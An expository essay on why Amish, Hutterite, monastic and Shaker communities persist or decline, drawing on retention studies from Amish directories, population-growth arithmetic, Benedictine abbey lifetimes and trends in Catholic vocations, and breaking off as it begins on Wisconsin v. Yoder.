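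Amish children speak Pennsylvania German at home, learn to read standard German for church, and use English with outsiders. Choy disputes some economists' view that minorities persist mainly because the majority's language is hard to learn. Choy argues that a language barrier can't be what keeps the Amish, because most of them speak English fluently and have good economic reasons to assimilate. The dialect may still matter in a smaller way, as a sign of who belongs. Language probably matters more in the Mennonite colonies of Latin America, where fewer people speak the national language well.

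Marriage reinforces the other arrangements. Amish members may marry only within the church and only after baptism, so a young man who wants to marry an Amish woman must first take a lifelong vow. Hostetler and Huntington report that ministers meet the candidates the day before baptism and offer them a last chance to turn back. Few do, because by then most of their friends are making the same promise. A married member who later has doubts would have to leave a spouse and children who do not share those doubts in order to leave the church.

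### Keeping groups small

The Amish build no churches, so a district can only have as many people as fit into a house or barn for worship, roughly 20 to 40 households. When a district gets too big, its members divide it in two. Hutterites divide their colonies so that every adult has work. Both practices keep groups small enough that members know each other well and notice who isn't doing their share.

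Small size also makes mutual aid workable. Each district has a deacon who looks after a fund for members in need, and richer members may have to lend money without interest to poorer ones who want to buy a house or start a business. People are probably more willing to make interest-free loans to someone they see every other Sunday.

*Congregational Cohesion, Retention, and the Consequences of Size Reduction* (Stein, Corcoran and colleagues, 2020) used Amish directories to trace the family ties within one Old Order congregation over time. Cohesion, meaning how closely family ties connected the members, was lower when the congregation was larger, and a more cohesive congregation kept more of its members. Dividing the congregation did not always help, because cohesion fell if the households with the most connections went to the other half.

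The study covers a single church and counts households that move to another Amish district as departures, even though they have not abandoned Amish values. It therefore shows how a district holds together, but not why people stay Amish.

### Selection by departure

The members least attached to a community are the most likely to leave, so those who remain are more attached on average, and more alike. Church splits have much the same effect.

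As a rough calculation, suppose the attachment of 100 young people follows a bell curve and the 15 least attached leave, which is about the largest share the Amish lose. The average person who stays is then more attached than about 61 percent of the original 100, and the spread of attachment is a fifth narrower. If children resemble their parents in attachment, through upbringing or genes, the next generation starts out somewhat more attached. Some of the narrowing disappears because children differ from their parents.

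The real effect of selection must be weaker, since people also leave over a romance, a job or a quarrel with a bishop. Selection can even remove people the community would like to keep, as the kibbutzim found with their most productive members. But it works in every generation, and nobody has to plan it. It may explain part of the stability that outsiders attribute to upbringing.

### Upbringing, selection or fear of loss

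Members may stay because they were raised to hold the community's values, because people who didn't hold them have already left, or because they would lose too much by leaving. Wright, describing Iannaccone's work, notes that members of strict churches have invested heavily in them and often have few friends elsewhere. The possible losses for a baptized Amish adult include family meals and an inheritance.

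The evidence so far doesn't separate these explanations well, because the same institutions serve all three. A school that ends at 14 teaches Amish values and also reduces what a young person could earn outside. A dress code puts off the half-hearted and reminds everyone else who they are. Each of the three explanations would predict that a high proportion of children join the church.

Members' stated reasons for staying are of limited help. Someone who fears losing her family has a motive to believe what her family believes, and after twenty years the belief may be sincere. Choy found that some children want to leave against their parents' wishes, so upbringing does fail with some of them, but this finding does not show how many of the others stay out of fear.

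The 1972 ruling offers a better test because it changed one thing at a known date. Researchers can compare Amish people who reached high-school age before and after the ruling, in states that had enforced attendance and in states that had not. If the later group joined the church at a higher rate in the strict states but not elsewhere, schooling probably made a difference. The test is limited because many Amish teenagers already avoided high school before 1972. In Pennsylvania, an official compromise let them work at home and attend a class for a few hours a week. Factory jobs were also replacing farm work in the same years, which makes the effect of schooling harder to isolate.

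Even a clear result would leave open why schooling matters. Two more years in a public high school would give an Amish sixteen-year-old new ideas and friends, which would weaken the influence of their upbringing. It would also improve their chances of earning a living outside, so they would have less to lose by leaving. Comparing people born in different years cannot separate these two effects. Comparing siblings would help with selection bias, since they share most of their upbringing. If one stays and another leaves, the difference must come mostly from something else, such as temperament, whom they hoped to marry, or what they stood to inherit.

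## How many young Amish and Hutterites stay?

Most evidence on how many Amish children join the church comes from directories the Amish print for their own use. Every few years a settlement (all the church districts in one area) publishes a book listing its households with their births, marriages, occupations and grown children. Meyers recounts in *A Demographic Profile of the Elkhart-LaGrange Old Order Amish Settlement* (2022) that Johns Hopkins University produced the first such book in northern Indiana in 1970 for genetic research, and that the Amish compiled the next one themselves a decade later.

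### How researchers count

The retention rate is the share of children raised in a community who are members as adults. To estimate it, researchers check whether the grown children of parents listed in a directory are still members. Greksa and Korbin used the 1993 directory of the Geauga settlement and sorted everyone aged 18 or over into three groups: Amish in Geauga, Amish in another settlement, and no longer Amish. Both Amish groups count as retained.

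Parents supply the directory's information and sometimes leave a child's status blank. Greksa and Korbin counted such children as non-Amish if they had no directory entry of their own. These doubtful cases made up about 29 percent of the non-Amish group, and some were probably Amish people who had moved away. If all of them were, the share who had left the Amish would drop from 8.3 percent to 5.9 percent.

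Other errors probably push the estimate in the opposite direction. A couple who leave the church with small children disappear from the directory, so nobody counts those children as lost. The directory also does not show whether someone left before or after baptism, and Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* says a few members leave after baptism.

Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimate that the database of 71 directories they used leaves out around 10 percent of the Amish. Those left out include many of the strictest groups, which are not known to produce directories, and small settlements in states without a statewide directory. Small settlements can lose far more of their children than large ones. In one Illinois settlement, 51 percent of adults left between 1936 and 1966, though this figure comes from only 36 families in a community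 that had recently split into factions. A settlement that breaks up publishes no further directories, so the settlements that lose the most people are the least likely to appear in the statistics.

Retention figures are also always out of date, because children must grow up before anyone can count how many stayed. The 71 directories have a median year of 2015, according to Amish America's *Study*, so nearly everyone over 25 in them grew up before smartphones were common.

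### Geauga County

The 1993 Geauga directory listed 674 families with at least one adult child, and 3,768 adult children in all. Of these, 83.3 percent were Amish and still in the settlement, 8.5 percent were Amish elsewhere, and 8.3 percent were not Amish. Departures fell steeply from earlier to later birth years. The table combines Greksa and Korbin's figures for men and women.

| Born | People | Amish, in Geauga | Amish, elsewhere | Not Amish |
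|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 181 | 51.4% | 17.1% | 31.5% |
| 1938–47 | 467 | 65.7% | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| 1948–57 | 785 | 75.0% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| 1958–67 | 1,036 | 87.4% | 7.7% | 4.9% |

The youngest group was between 25 and 35 in 1993, so a few more may have left since. But most people who leave do so as young adults, so later departures are unlikely to have brought the figure close to 30 percent. The figure for the oldest group is the least reliable. It covers only 181 people, presumably because few people born around 1930 still had a parent to list them in 1993.

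Men and women left at almost the same rate in every group, but departures were concentrated in certain families. Given family sizes, somewhat more than a third of families would have lost at least one child if every child had been equally likely to leave, but only 22 percent did. Twenty-two families, about 3 percent of the total, lost four or more children each and accounted for 37 percent of all departures. When the eldest child left, at least one younger sibling also left in 60 percent of families, compared with 15 percent when the eldest stayed.

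Greksa and Korbin think the parents in these few families were probably less successful at passing on Amish values. They also note that an older sibling who has left can show a younger one what leaving involves. The data can't separate these explanations. Church office seems to have made little difference. About 19 percent of the families of bishops, ministers and deacons had a child leave the Amish, against 23 percent of other families, a difference that is not statistically significant.

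### Other settlements

Greksa and Korbin compare Geauga with earlier studies of the three largest settlements. In Elkhart-LaGrange, Indiana, about 18 percent of people born in the early 1920s left, compared with 5 percent of those born in the late 1960s. Men there were about twice as likely as women to leave. In Holmes County, Ohio, 23 percent of those born between 1935 and 1944 left, and 15 percent of those born in the next ten years. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, researchers found losses of 18 to 24 percent for 1900 to 1939. An anthropologist who interviewed 61 women there in 1962 and 1972 found that fewer than 10 percent of their children had left.

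The studies used different methods, and the Lancaster interviews are a small sample. But departures fell in all of these settlements, so the decline was not unique to Geauga.

National figures are a little lower than the most recent ones for Geauga and Elkhart-LaGrange. Cory Anderson, a demographer who helped build the database of 71 directories, told Penn State that about 85 percent of people born Amish stay, and that fewer seem to have left in recent years. The national average can be 85 percent while some places keep 95 percent, because it includes more liberal churches that lose many of their children.

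The link between farming and children staying Amish varies by settlement. In Lancaster, the children of men who did not farm were 5.7 times as likely to leave as farmers' children. The researchers thought this was because farmers had saved more money to buy land for their children. In Elkhart-LaGrange the difference was small and not significant, and in Geauga farmers had no advantage over wage laborers. The Lancaster data are older, and people there still value farming above other work, so these findings may all be correct.

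### Why fewer left as contact with outsiders grew

Departures fell even though young Amish people were meeting more outsiders than their parents had. Many young men worked in factories with non-Amish colleagues, and many young women worked outside the community before marriage, at the age when both were deciding whether to join the church.

Amish schools may be one reason fewer people left. Almost everyone born between 1958 and 1967 turned 14 after the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish children could stop school at eighth grade. But in Geauga the share who left had already fallen from 31.5 to 11.1 percent among people who turned 14 before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain that part of the fall. The Amish were building their own elementary schools in the 1950s and 1960s, and these may have contributed.

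Wage work probably helped too, despite bringing contact with outsiders. Once the church accepted it, a son who could not get a farm had less reason to move away or leave the church. If a land shortage had still been driving people out of Geauga, more of them should have moved to other Amish settlements as the population grew, but slightly fewer did. Greksa and Korbin favor an idea from research on Elkhart-LaGrange, that Amish men treat a factory job as a way to support a family and take their identity from church and community.

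They also suggest that Amish and non-Amish life have grown further apart, so that plain dress and buggies mark Amish identity more sharply. Young people who know both ways of life may prefer the Amish one. Hickey (2011), in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, agrees about the widening gap but stresses that leaving has become harder. In 1950 about two-thirds of American adults had not finished high school, so a young man with eight years of schooling was not unusual. By 1990 only about a quarter had not finished, so someone who left the Amish then was at a much greater disadvantage. Hickey adds that easier divorce, legal abortion and internet pornography have made the outside world look more dangerous to people with an Amish upbringing.

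Events in the middle of the century may also have led more people in the older groups to leave. People born between 1928 and 1937 became adults when the mission movement was drawing some Old Order members toward Mennonite churches and many young men were doing alternative service in hospitals far from home instead of serving in the military. Alternative service is unlikely to be the main reason in Geauga, because women there left about as often as men. Selection could also have played a part, since so many people in the older groups left that those who stayed and raised children would have been the more attached members.

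### Do stricter churches keep more of their children?

Hickey gives 2005 retention rates for three Amish affiliations in Ohio, taken from Charles Hurst and David McConnell's study of the Holmes County settlement. The Andy Weaver Amish, a very conservative group, kept 97 percent of their children. The Old Order kept 86 percent and the more liberal New Order 60 percent, and the average for all groups was 83 percent. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports a similar pattern nationally, with losses of less than 6 percent in more traditional groups and about half in the most progressive ones.

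The Swartzentruber Amish, the strictest large group in Holmes County, are not in the ranking because they do not take part in the directory. Iannaccone's model implies that rules can become so demanding that committed people start leaving, and the Swartzentruber Amish are the Amish group most likely to have reached that point. Without a comparable figure for them, it is unclear whether retention keeps rising with strictness or peaks around the Andy Weaver Amish.

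Hickey and the sociologist Donald Kraybill, whom MAP Ministry cites, give several reasons why strictness might cause retention:

- Young people from strict groups are less prepared to earn a living outside. They often live in more secluded places, and the outside world intimidates them more.
- Strict groups teach their children that leaving leads to hell.
- Children of progressive Amish have a shorter step to take, since some churches that permit cars live much as they do. Those who leave strict groups are more likely to join no church at all.

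The screening effect in Iannaccone's model would predict the opposite ranking, with stricter churches losing more of their half-hearted young people. If strictness raises Amish retention, it probably does so mainly by making the alternatives less attractive or harder to reach. Strict parents even supervise their teenagers less than liberal parents do in the years before baptism.

But the ranking probably exaggerates the effect. If a researcher counts everyone who is still Amish as retained, an Andy Weaver child who moves to the Old Order counts as retained. A New Order child who takes a similar step toward the modern world often joins a church that allows cars and counts as lost, even though both children have kept most of their parents' beliefs.

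Some families also move to another settlement because they want stricter or looser rules, so parents in a liberal church may already have been less attached to Amish life. Their children would leave more often even if the church's rules had no effect. In Geauga, 47 percent of families with a child who had left the Amish also had a child who had moved to another Amish settlement, compared with 22 percent of other families. Greksa and Korbin suspect that dissatisfaction leads to both, but family size must explain part of the link, because larger families are more likely to have both a child who left and a child who moved.

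Changes over time are also hard to explain by strictness alone. Amish churches relaxed their rules on telephones and factory work during the same decades that retention rose. A church's distance from the surrounding society may matter more than the number of its rules, and this distance could have grown even as the rules loosened, because American life changed faster.

Like the Amish and Hutterites, the Quakers once dressed plainly, kept apart and expelled members who broke the rules. In the nineteenth century they lost many of their young people, and Hickey says their communities either relaxed their discipline or died out. Children of Quakers were members from birth, so they had no period of freedom and never made a formal adult commitment. Expelled members lost little, because they could keep close ties with family and friends. Hickey argues that the Quakers were strict and lenient at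 the wrong times. He calls his answers tentative, and Quaker culture was also closer to that of the surrounding society, partly because Quakers spoke English. Still, the Quaker case is good evidence that strict rules alone are not enough to keep young people in a community.

### How retention and family size produce growth

A population with almost no converts grows or shrinks according to a simple formula:

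growth per generation = (children per woman × retention rate) ÷ 2

With five children per woman and 85 percent retention, each generation is 5 × 0.85 ÷ 2 = 2.1 times as large as the one before. The formula divides by two because each child has two parents. The population holds steady when the result is 1, so an Amish church averaging five children per woman needs to keep only 40 percent of them (2 ÷ 5) to avoid shrinking. The formula ignores deaths in childhood, which are few today.

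Elizabethtown College says that Amish families have five or more children on average. Anderson's figure is 6.1 children per woman, and 7.2 for married women by age 50, compared with a national average of about 1.5. Stone and his colleagues checked the directories against a large government survey, the American Community Survey, which does not ask about religion. They identified probable Amish households by language (Pennsylvania Dutch, also called Pennsylvania German) and, in narrower samples, by having no telephone and living on a farm. Both sources gave just over six children per woman. The agreement is reassuring because the survey can include strict groups that publish no directory.

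Family size rises steeply with strictness. Troyer (2022), in *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio*, counted live births among women aged 45 and over in five groups. The table shows his figures beside the 2005 retention rates, with the results of the formula.

| Group, from least to most strict | Births per woman | Retention, 2005 | Growth per generation | Break-even retention |
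|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.76 | 60% | 1.7 times | 35% |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 86% | 2.6 times | 33% |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | 3.8 times | 26% |
| Hostetler | 8.68 | no figure | | 23% |
| Swartzentruber | 10.42 | no figure | | 19% |

The Swartzentruber Amish would grow even if four in five of their children left, so their growth is almost no guide to their retention. The growth column combines two studies of women and children from different years, so it is only a rough guide, and its figure for the New Order looks too high. *Amish Population Pyramids* (Colyer, Stein and colleagues, 2022) compared the ages of members in the 2010 Holmes directory and found that the Andy Weaver and Old Order churches had the broad base of children typical of fast growth. The New Order had the even age structure of a population that is growing slowly if at all. Younger New Order couples may be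 having fewer children than the women Troyer counted, or the New Order may be losing adults as well as the young.

Stone and his colleagues found some evidence of birth control in the less strict groups. Amish wives in the directories would have about 7.1 children at current rates, fewer than in historical populations that did not limit births. Among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without telephones, probably the most traditional households in the survey, the figure was 11.2 and there was no sign of birth control. If contraception spreads among the larger and more moderate churches, Amish growth could slow even if young people leave no more often than now.

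The formula fits the observed growth well. The Amish population rose from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in 2026, or 3.1 percent a year, a rate that doubles the population in about 22 years. If a generation is about 29 years, roughly the average age of an Amish mother at a birth, the formula gives a doubling time of 21 years for 6.1 children per family and 85 percent retention. With five children and the same retention, doubling would take 27 years, so completed families must average more than five.

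As a rule of thumb, Elizabethtown College says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) puts the population at 177,910 in 2000. Growth matched the rule from then until 2017 and has been slightly slower since. Smaller families or more departures could explain the change, but so could small errors in the population estimates.

Even the oldest Geauga group, which kept about 68 percent of its members, would have doubled in a generation at six children per woman (6 × 0.68 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.04). Large families matter at least as much as retention to Amish growth, so someone who looked only at the population total could have missed a much lower retention rate.

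Converts add almost nothing to the Amish population. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched the directories for people who had grown up outside the Amish and joined as adults, looking for unusual surnames and asking two well-informed converts to fill the gaps. Amish America reports that they found 154 in nearly a century: 22 married couples, 64 single men and 46 single women. These converts equal 0.146 percent of the baptized members alive in 2010, and many of them later left. The count excludes people from closely related groups, such as Low German Mennonites, whom the researchers expected to number no more than the converts they counted. The Geauga settlement alone lost 311 of the adult children in its 1993 directory, about twice as many people.

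Twenty-four of the 154 converts belonged to a small network of churches in Maine that worship in English. Anderson and Thiehoff infer that churches could attract more converts by making themselves easier to join. But the Amish do not seek converts, and newcomers usually have to learn a language as well as a way of life.

### Hutterites

Hutterite retention was once even higher than Amish retention. The sociologist John Hostetler documented a rate of 98 percent into the 1970s, according to Nolt, whose team carried out the recent census. Nolt told Anabaptist World that the rate is lower today but similar to that of other plain groups, and that he does not think it has been falling steadily. Sociologists were already studying departures by 1982, when Peter, Boldt and colleagues published *The dynamics of religious defection among Hutterites*.

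According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hutterites in Canada*, some young people have always left their colonies, but most used to return. Counting everyone who leaves in a given year would therefore exaggerate the permanent loss, and rates from different decades may not be comparable if fewer people now return.

Retention figures by sex and by branch are scarce. For the branches, the nearest substitute is growth in the number of colonies. Between 2009 and 2024, the number grew by 16.5 percent among the Lehrerleut, 12.6 percent among the Dariusleut and 8.9 percent among the Schmiedeleut. Nolt speculates that the Schmiedeleut grew more slowly because of continuing disillusionment after their division in 1992. But these percentages are a poor guide to how many young people leave, because a branch can also add colonies slowly if it has fewer births or lets its colonies grow larger.

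The Hutterite birth rate has fallen far more than the Amish rate. Hutterite women had more than ten children on average until the middle of the twentieth century, and demographers still use them as a standard example of childbearing without birth control. By 1990 the average was 4.8. In their 2010 book on the Hutterites, Rod Janzen and Max Stanton attribute the drop to later marriage, smaller families and more departures. Nolt suggests that housing may also matter, because colonies build homes to a fairly standard plan and a couple cannot simply add a room, as an Amish family can.

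The formula gives a rough estimate of retention. The Hutterite population was probably between 47,000 and 55,000 in 2009 and was 58,392 in 2024, so it grew by between 0.4 and 1.4 percent a year. Even at the higher rate, the population would double in about 48 years, more than twice as long as the Amish take. At that rate it grows 1.5 times over a generation of 29 years, so children per woman times retention must equal about 3. If women still had 4.8 children, only about 63 percent of those children could stay. If 85 percent stay, as Nolt's comparison with other plain groups implies, women must now have about 3.6 children.

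Smaller families seem the more likely explanation, given the trend up to 1990, but the 2009 population is only an estimate. Canadian figures suggest faster growth. The 2016 census counted 35,010 people in Hutterite colonies in Canada, and the 2024 directory lists about 41,800 in the Canadian provinces, an increase of 2.2 percent a year. At that rate, retention could be close to 80 percent with 4.8 children per woman. The census may have missed people whom the colonies' own directory includes, in which case the true growth was slower. A second directory with population figures would allow a much better estimate, because researchers could compare two counts made the same way.

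## How do monastic orders last without children of their own?

An Amish church with no converts can double in a generation, but a monastery with no converts dies out with its youngest monk. Because monks and nuns are celibate, the size of a house depends on two numbers:

membership = entrants per year × average years of stay

If one man a year enters an abbey at 25 and everyone stays until he dies at 75, the abbey will settle at 50 monks (1 entrant a year × 50 years). If half of the entrants left after two years, the average stay would be 26 years and the abbey would have 26 monks. An abbey can therefore grow by attracting more candidates or by losing fewer of them.

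If entries halve, to one man every two years, the abbey eventually shrinks to 25 monks. The decline takes fifty years because the monks who entered before the drop are still there. The table compares this with an abbey where entries stop completely.

| Years after the change | Monks if entries halve | Average age | Monks if entries stop | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
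| 10 | 45 | 52 | 40 | 55 |
| 20 | 40 | 54 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 | 35 | 54 | 20 | 65 |
| 40 | 30 | 53 | 10 | 70 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 0 | |

Ten years after entries halve, the abbey has lost only a tenth of its monks, so a headcount badly understates the problem. If entries stop, the abbey loses 2 percent of its monks a year at first and 10 percent a year after forty years. An order that loses a growing percentage of its members each year is therefore probably getting very few entrants.

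### How long abbeys last

*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008; revised in the *Journal of Management History*, 2010) uses the dates of every Benedictine abbey for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys lasted 604 years on average. The researchers then left out the years before 1000, when Benedictine monasticism did not yet have a distinct form, and counted an abbey that closed and later reopened as two, which gave 150 foundations with an average lifetime of 463 years.

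| What happened to the abbey | Number | Average lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 287 so far |
| Outside force, such as the Reformation or secularization | 79 | 568 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | 540 |
| Mismanagement (poor discipline, insolvency, too few recruits) | 20 | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church, whose clergy could own property | 11 | 313 |
| Loss of control, including hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

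The last three rows are internal failures, which make up about a quarter of the 150 foundations. The abbeys lasted about 69,000 years in total, so one failed from within roughly once in every 1,700 years of operation. Outside force closed abbeys about twice as often.

The average lifetime of 463 years is weaker evidence of good management than it seems. According to the appendix, secularization closed 58 of the abbeys between 1802 and 1812, nearly half of all closures. Many had opened in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, so their long lifetimes largely reflect the time between a medieval wave of foundings and the Napoleonic era.

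Internal and external causes are also hard to separate. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that an abbey's wealth or bad reputation may have helped turn politicians against it. They also distinguish abbeys that Protestants forcibly closed from those that gave up during the Reformation because fewer men wanted to be monks. The abbey at Biburg in Bavaria, for example, had problems with discipline and money, and by 1554 it had no monks left. An Irish-founded abbey in Würzburg ran out of novices twice, in 1497 and, after reopening in 1504, again in 1547.

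Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' durability mainly to these features:

- Monks with permanent vows elect their abbot, and each has an equal vote. They also vote on whether to admit a novice as a full member. Abbots traditionally served for life, but some abbeys now limit the term to 12 years.
- Every four or five years, delegates from the regional association of abbeys visit each house. They inspect the accounts, interview the monks, and ask about discipline and abuse of authority. The main purpose is to make the community reflect on itself.
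- Candidates go through a long trial, much like the Carthusian one, so both sides can back out for more than four years.

These explanations are plausible, and the long trial period resembles the screening in Iannaccone's model of strict churches. But the abbeys all had much the same system, so the study can't show that the system is why they lasted. Land, endowments and the protection of the Catholic Church may have mattered as much. The researchers also warn that uniform values can lead to groupthink and excessive deference to a leader, and that lifelong commitment can trap people who want to leave.

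### Closures by governments

Four governments or groups of governments carried out most of the great closures:

- **England, 1536–1540.** Henry VIII closed more than 800 religious houses, starting with the smaller ones, and took their property. Many of the monks received pensions.
- **The Habsburg lands, from 1782.** Emperor Joseph II closed several hundred houses, beginning with contemplative orders such as the Carthusians, because he thought monks who did not teach, nurse or run parishes were useless. He used the proceeds to fund parishes.
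- **France, 1789–1792.** The revolutionary National Assembly took over church property in 1789 and ended legal recognition of monastic vows in 1790. It spared teaching and nursing communities for about two years.
- **Germany, 1802–1803.** German princes had lost territory west of the Rhine to France. A law of the Holy Roman Empire let them take church lands as compensation, and Bavaria closed almost all of its monasteries.

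Money was a motive in every case. Joseph II's choice of targets also suggests that strict enclosure, which protects a community's values from outside influence, can make the community harder to defend politically. A good abbot and regular visitations gave little protection, since a single decision could close every house in a territory.

Orders with houses in several countries could recover from closures. Eleven of the 58 abbeys in the Zurich appendix later reopened as abbeys, beginning with Marienberg in 1816. King Ludwig I supported several of those in Bavaria. They could reopen because monks elsewhere still lived by the Rule of Benedict and could teach it to newcomers.

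The English Benedictines came much closer to extinction. By 1607 the elderly Sigebert Buckley was the last surviving monk of Westminster Abbey, which Queen Mary had briefly restored in the 1550s. He formally received two English priests into his community, and the present English Benedictine congregation traces its continuity through them. Most of its monks lived in exile on the Continent until the French Revolution drove them back to England.

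### The fall in vocations since the 1960s

The number of people entering Catholic religious life or the priesthood in Europe and North America fell sharply after the Second Vatican Council, the meeting of bishops that reformed the Church between 1962 and 1965. The United States had about 180,000 Catholic sisters in 1965 and has fewer than 40,000 now.

Germany had 28,973 women in religious orders at the end of 2002, 18,303 in 2013 and 8,770 in 2025, according to Clerical Whispers' *Number of religious in Germany continues to decline* (2026), which reports figures from the conference of German superiors. Their number fell by an average of about 4 percent a year from 2002 to 2013 and 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2025. In 2025 it fell by 7.4 percent, roughly the death rate of women in their eighties. The rate of loss is rising, as the formula predicts for a group with almost no entrants. The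 number of men fell by 4.2 percent in 2025, to 3,027.

The worldwide decline is much slower. Exaudi counts about 48,000 men religious, down by more than 600 in a year, and reports that the number of priests rose only in Africa and Asia. The number of Catholics is still growing. InfoVaticana's *We are 17.8% of the world population* (2026) puts it at 1.422 billion in 2024, up 1.14 percent in a year.

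The sociologists Stark and Finke give the best-known explanation in *Catholic religious vocations*. They argue that the Council greatly reduced the rewards of religious life but kept its main sacrifices, which are celibacy, poverty and obedience. Before the Council, Catholics widely believed that monks and nuns had chosen a holier way of life. The Council taught that all Christians are called to holiness, so a married teacher could feel as close to God as a nun without making those sacrifices. This is a variation on Iannaccone's argument, since it implies that high demands can attract people only if the benefits are also high.

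Stark and Finke rely partly on timing. Vocations fell immediately after the Council in Europe and North America, but much later in Portugal and Spain. They reject the view that women stopped entering because they had better careers available, since that would not explain why fewer men entered as well.

The Council and other social changes of the period could both have reduced vocations, and the timing alone can't separate their effects. Portugal and Spain were poorer than their northern neighbors and under dictatorships until the mid-1970s, so many social changes also came later there. Elsewhere, the years after the Council brought the contraceptive pill, smaller families and more places at university. A couple with two children may be less willing than a couple with seven to see one enter a convent.

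Another explanation is that fewer young people are raised as practicing Catholics. Wittberg, in *‘Fair-sized knolls’ in a secular field*, cites research showing that among Americans born since 1970 who grew up Catholic, about 10 percent attend Mass weekly and 21 percent have no religion. Catholic baptisms in the United States have fallen by more than half since 1970. These trends can't explain the first drop, because the people who would have entered in 1968 were baptized in the 1940s. But they probably explain much of the current shortage, so restoring the old rewards would bring back fewer people than Stark and Finke's theory might suggest.

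James Davidson, a sociologist at Purdue University, questions whether the numbers show a general decline. McAllister, in *‘Catholic vocations numbers have gone up steadily’*, reports his argument that deacons, who can be married, and lay ministers have become more numerous. Davidson's point is reasonable for the church as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to monks and nuns. It also fits Stark and Finke's theory fairly well, since people who can serve the church without celibacy have less reason to accept it.

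If Stark and Finke are right, strictly enclosed orders should have lost fewer recruits than teaching and nursing orders, because they changed less after the Council. But enclosed orders are too small for a clear comparison. An order of 300 monks who stay for 30 years on average needs only ten entrants a year worldwide to keep its size, and that number could easily be seven or thirteen by chance. The Carthusians have survived with a few hundred members, so a very strict order can last, but their survival doesn't show that strictness attracts more recruits.

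### The Shakers

The Shakers are a celibate Protestant group that Ann Lee brought from England to America in 1774. Like the Hutterites, they own their property in common. They had 1,632 members in 1803 and just over 4,000 by 1820, and their numbers stayed near that level for twenty years. Popular accounts, such as PBS's *The Shakers*, put the peak at nearly 6,000. They had 693 members in 1904, and the Association of Statisticians of American Religious Bodies' *United Society of Believers (Shakers)* lists 70 in 1943.

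Only the Shaker village at Sabbathday Lake in Maine is still active. Sister June Carpenter, who joined in 1989, died there in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026). Two members and a novice remain.

Benedictines have lasted for more than fourteen centuries despite being as celibate as the Shakers, probably because they belong to a church full of families who raise Catholic children. The Shakers had no such families, since anyone who fully accepted their beliefs had to give up sex. Bouchard, in *Sabbathday Lake Shaker Village*, attributes the Shakers' decline largely to celibacy, but the Benedictines' survival shows that celibacy can't be the whole explanation.

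For a time the Shakers partly made up for having no children of their own by taking in orphans and the children of poor families. *Tyringham by the Numbers* (Paterwic 2013) shows how this could hide a decline. Between 1840 and 1850, the number of Shakers in the village of Tyringham, Massachusetts, fell only from 107 to 91, but the number of adults fell from 64 to 46. By 1855 more than half of the residents were children, and many Shaker children left when they grew up. Once the villages stopped serving as orphanages, new members could come only by conversion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory*.

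Adult converts to the Shakers often did not stay long. Stein (1997), in *The "Not-So-Faithful" Believers*, used village journals to show that people constantly entered and left, and some returned several times. He thinks short-term Shakers probably outnumbered lasting ones over the group's history. He also cites the economic historian John Murray, who found that people born in cities were more likely to leave within a year and that by mid-century literate members left more often than illiterate ones. The Shakers may therefore have lost people they needed to run their businesses and schools.

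Easy entry did little to increase the size of the community at Sabbathday Lake. Close to 30 people joined and left during Brother Arnold Hadd's first 47 years there, according to the Sun Journal. If they stayed a year each on average, they added about 0.6 members at any given time (30 ÷ 47), and their combined years of membership were fewer than the 37 years Sister June stayed.

The Shaker villages also differed in whether they kept accepting new members. At Canterbury, New Hampshire, the three remaining eldresses closed membership in 1957, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* reports, so that community was certain to die out. Sabbathday Lake still accepts newcomers. They spend a year as novices, and after five years the community decides whether to make them full members.

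### Adult recruits and fixed values

Recruits from outside may pose little threat to a monastery's fixed values, even though they grew up with the host society's ideas, because they chose the rule as adults and a person who wants to change a monastery's way of life has little reason to enter it. Sister April Baxter, who joined the Shakers in 2025 at about 59, had already spent three years in an Episcopal convent.

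The Rule of Benedict lets parents offer a young son to the monastery, and many early medieval monks entered this way. The practice declined in the twelfth century, when reforming orders such as the Cistercians insisted on older entrants. The Benedictine way of life survived the change, so it seems to depend less on childhood upbringing than the Amish way of life probably does.

Newcomers are also outnumbered in a healthy house. In the abbey of 50 with one entrant a year, a novice learns from 49 men who already live by the rule, and new arrivals would take decades to become a majority. Much of the change in religious orders after the Council came from existing members and their superiors, who rewrote rules on dress and enclosure. Younger American entrants are now often more traditional than the older sisters who receive them. This would make sense if people who choose religious life in a secular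 society differ more from their contemporaries than earlier entrants did.

A very small community loses this protection. Of the three people now at Sabbathday Lake, two arrived in 2025 or 2026, so Brother Arnold, who is in his late sixties, is the only one with long experience of Shaker life. The newcomers can also learn from the village's historical records, which Sister June, a trained librarian, spent years organizing.

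## Why do open societies tolerate these communities, and where does toleration stop?

A king could close even a well-run monastery, and Amish settlements and Hutterite colonies are just as vulnerable to the state. Their members refuse to use force, so they depend on outside police. In 2011, followers of Sam Mullet, who led an Amish group at Bergholz, Ohio, cut the beards and hair of Amish people who had opposed him. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, a federal court convicted sixteen of them of hate crimes the next year, but an appeals court later overturned those convictions.

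Enclaves also need customers, employers and hospitals. Amish carpenters and factory workers earn their income largely from outsiders, and Amish families go to ordinary hospitals for surgery. This costs the host society little, because members mostly pay for what they use. Exemptions from general laws on schooling, taxes, military service and vaccination are harder to get, and most conflicts between enclaves and their host societies are about these exemptions.

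### Wisconsin v. Yoder

Amish parents lost disputes over schooling for decades. In 1937 more than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites signed a petition against a Pennsylvania law that raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15, and two years later some families moved to Maryland in frustration. State courts in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Kansas ruled against Amish parents between 1951 and 1966.

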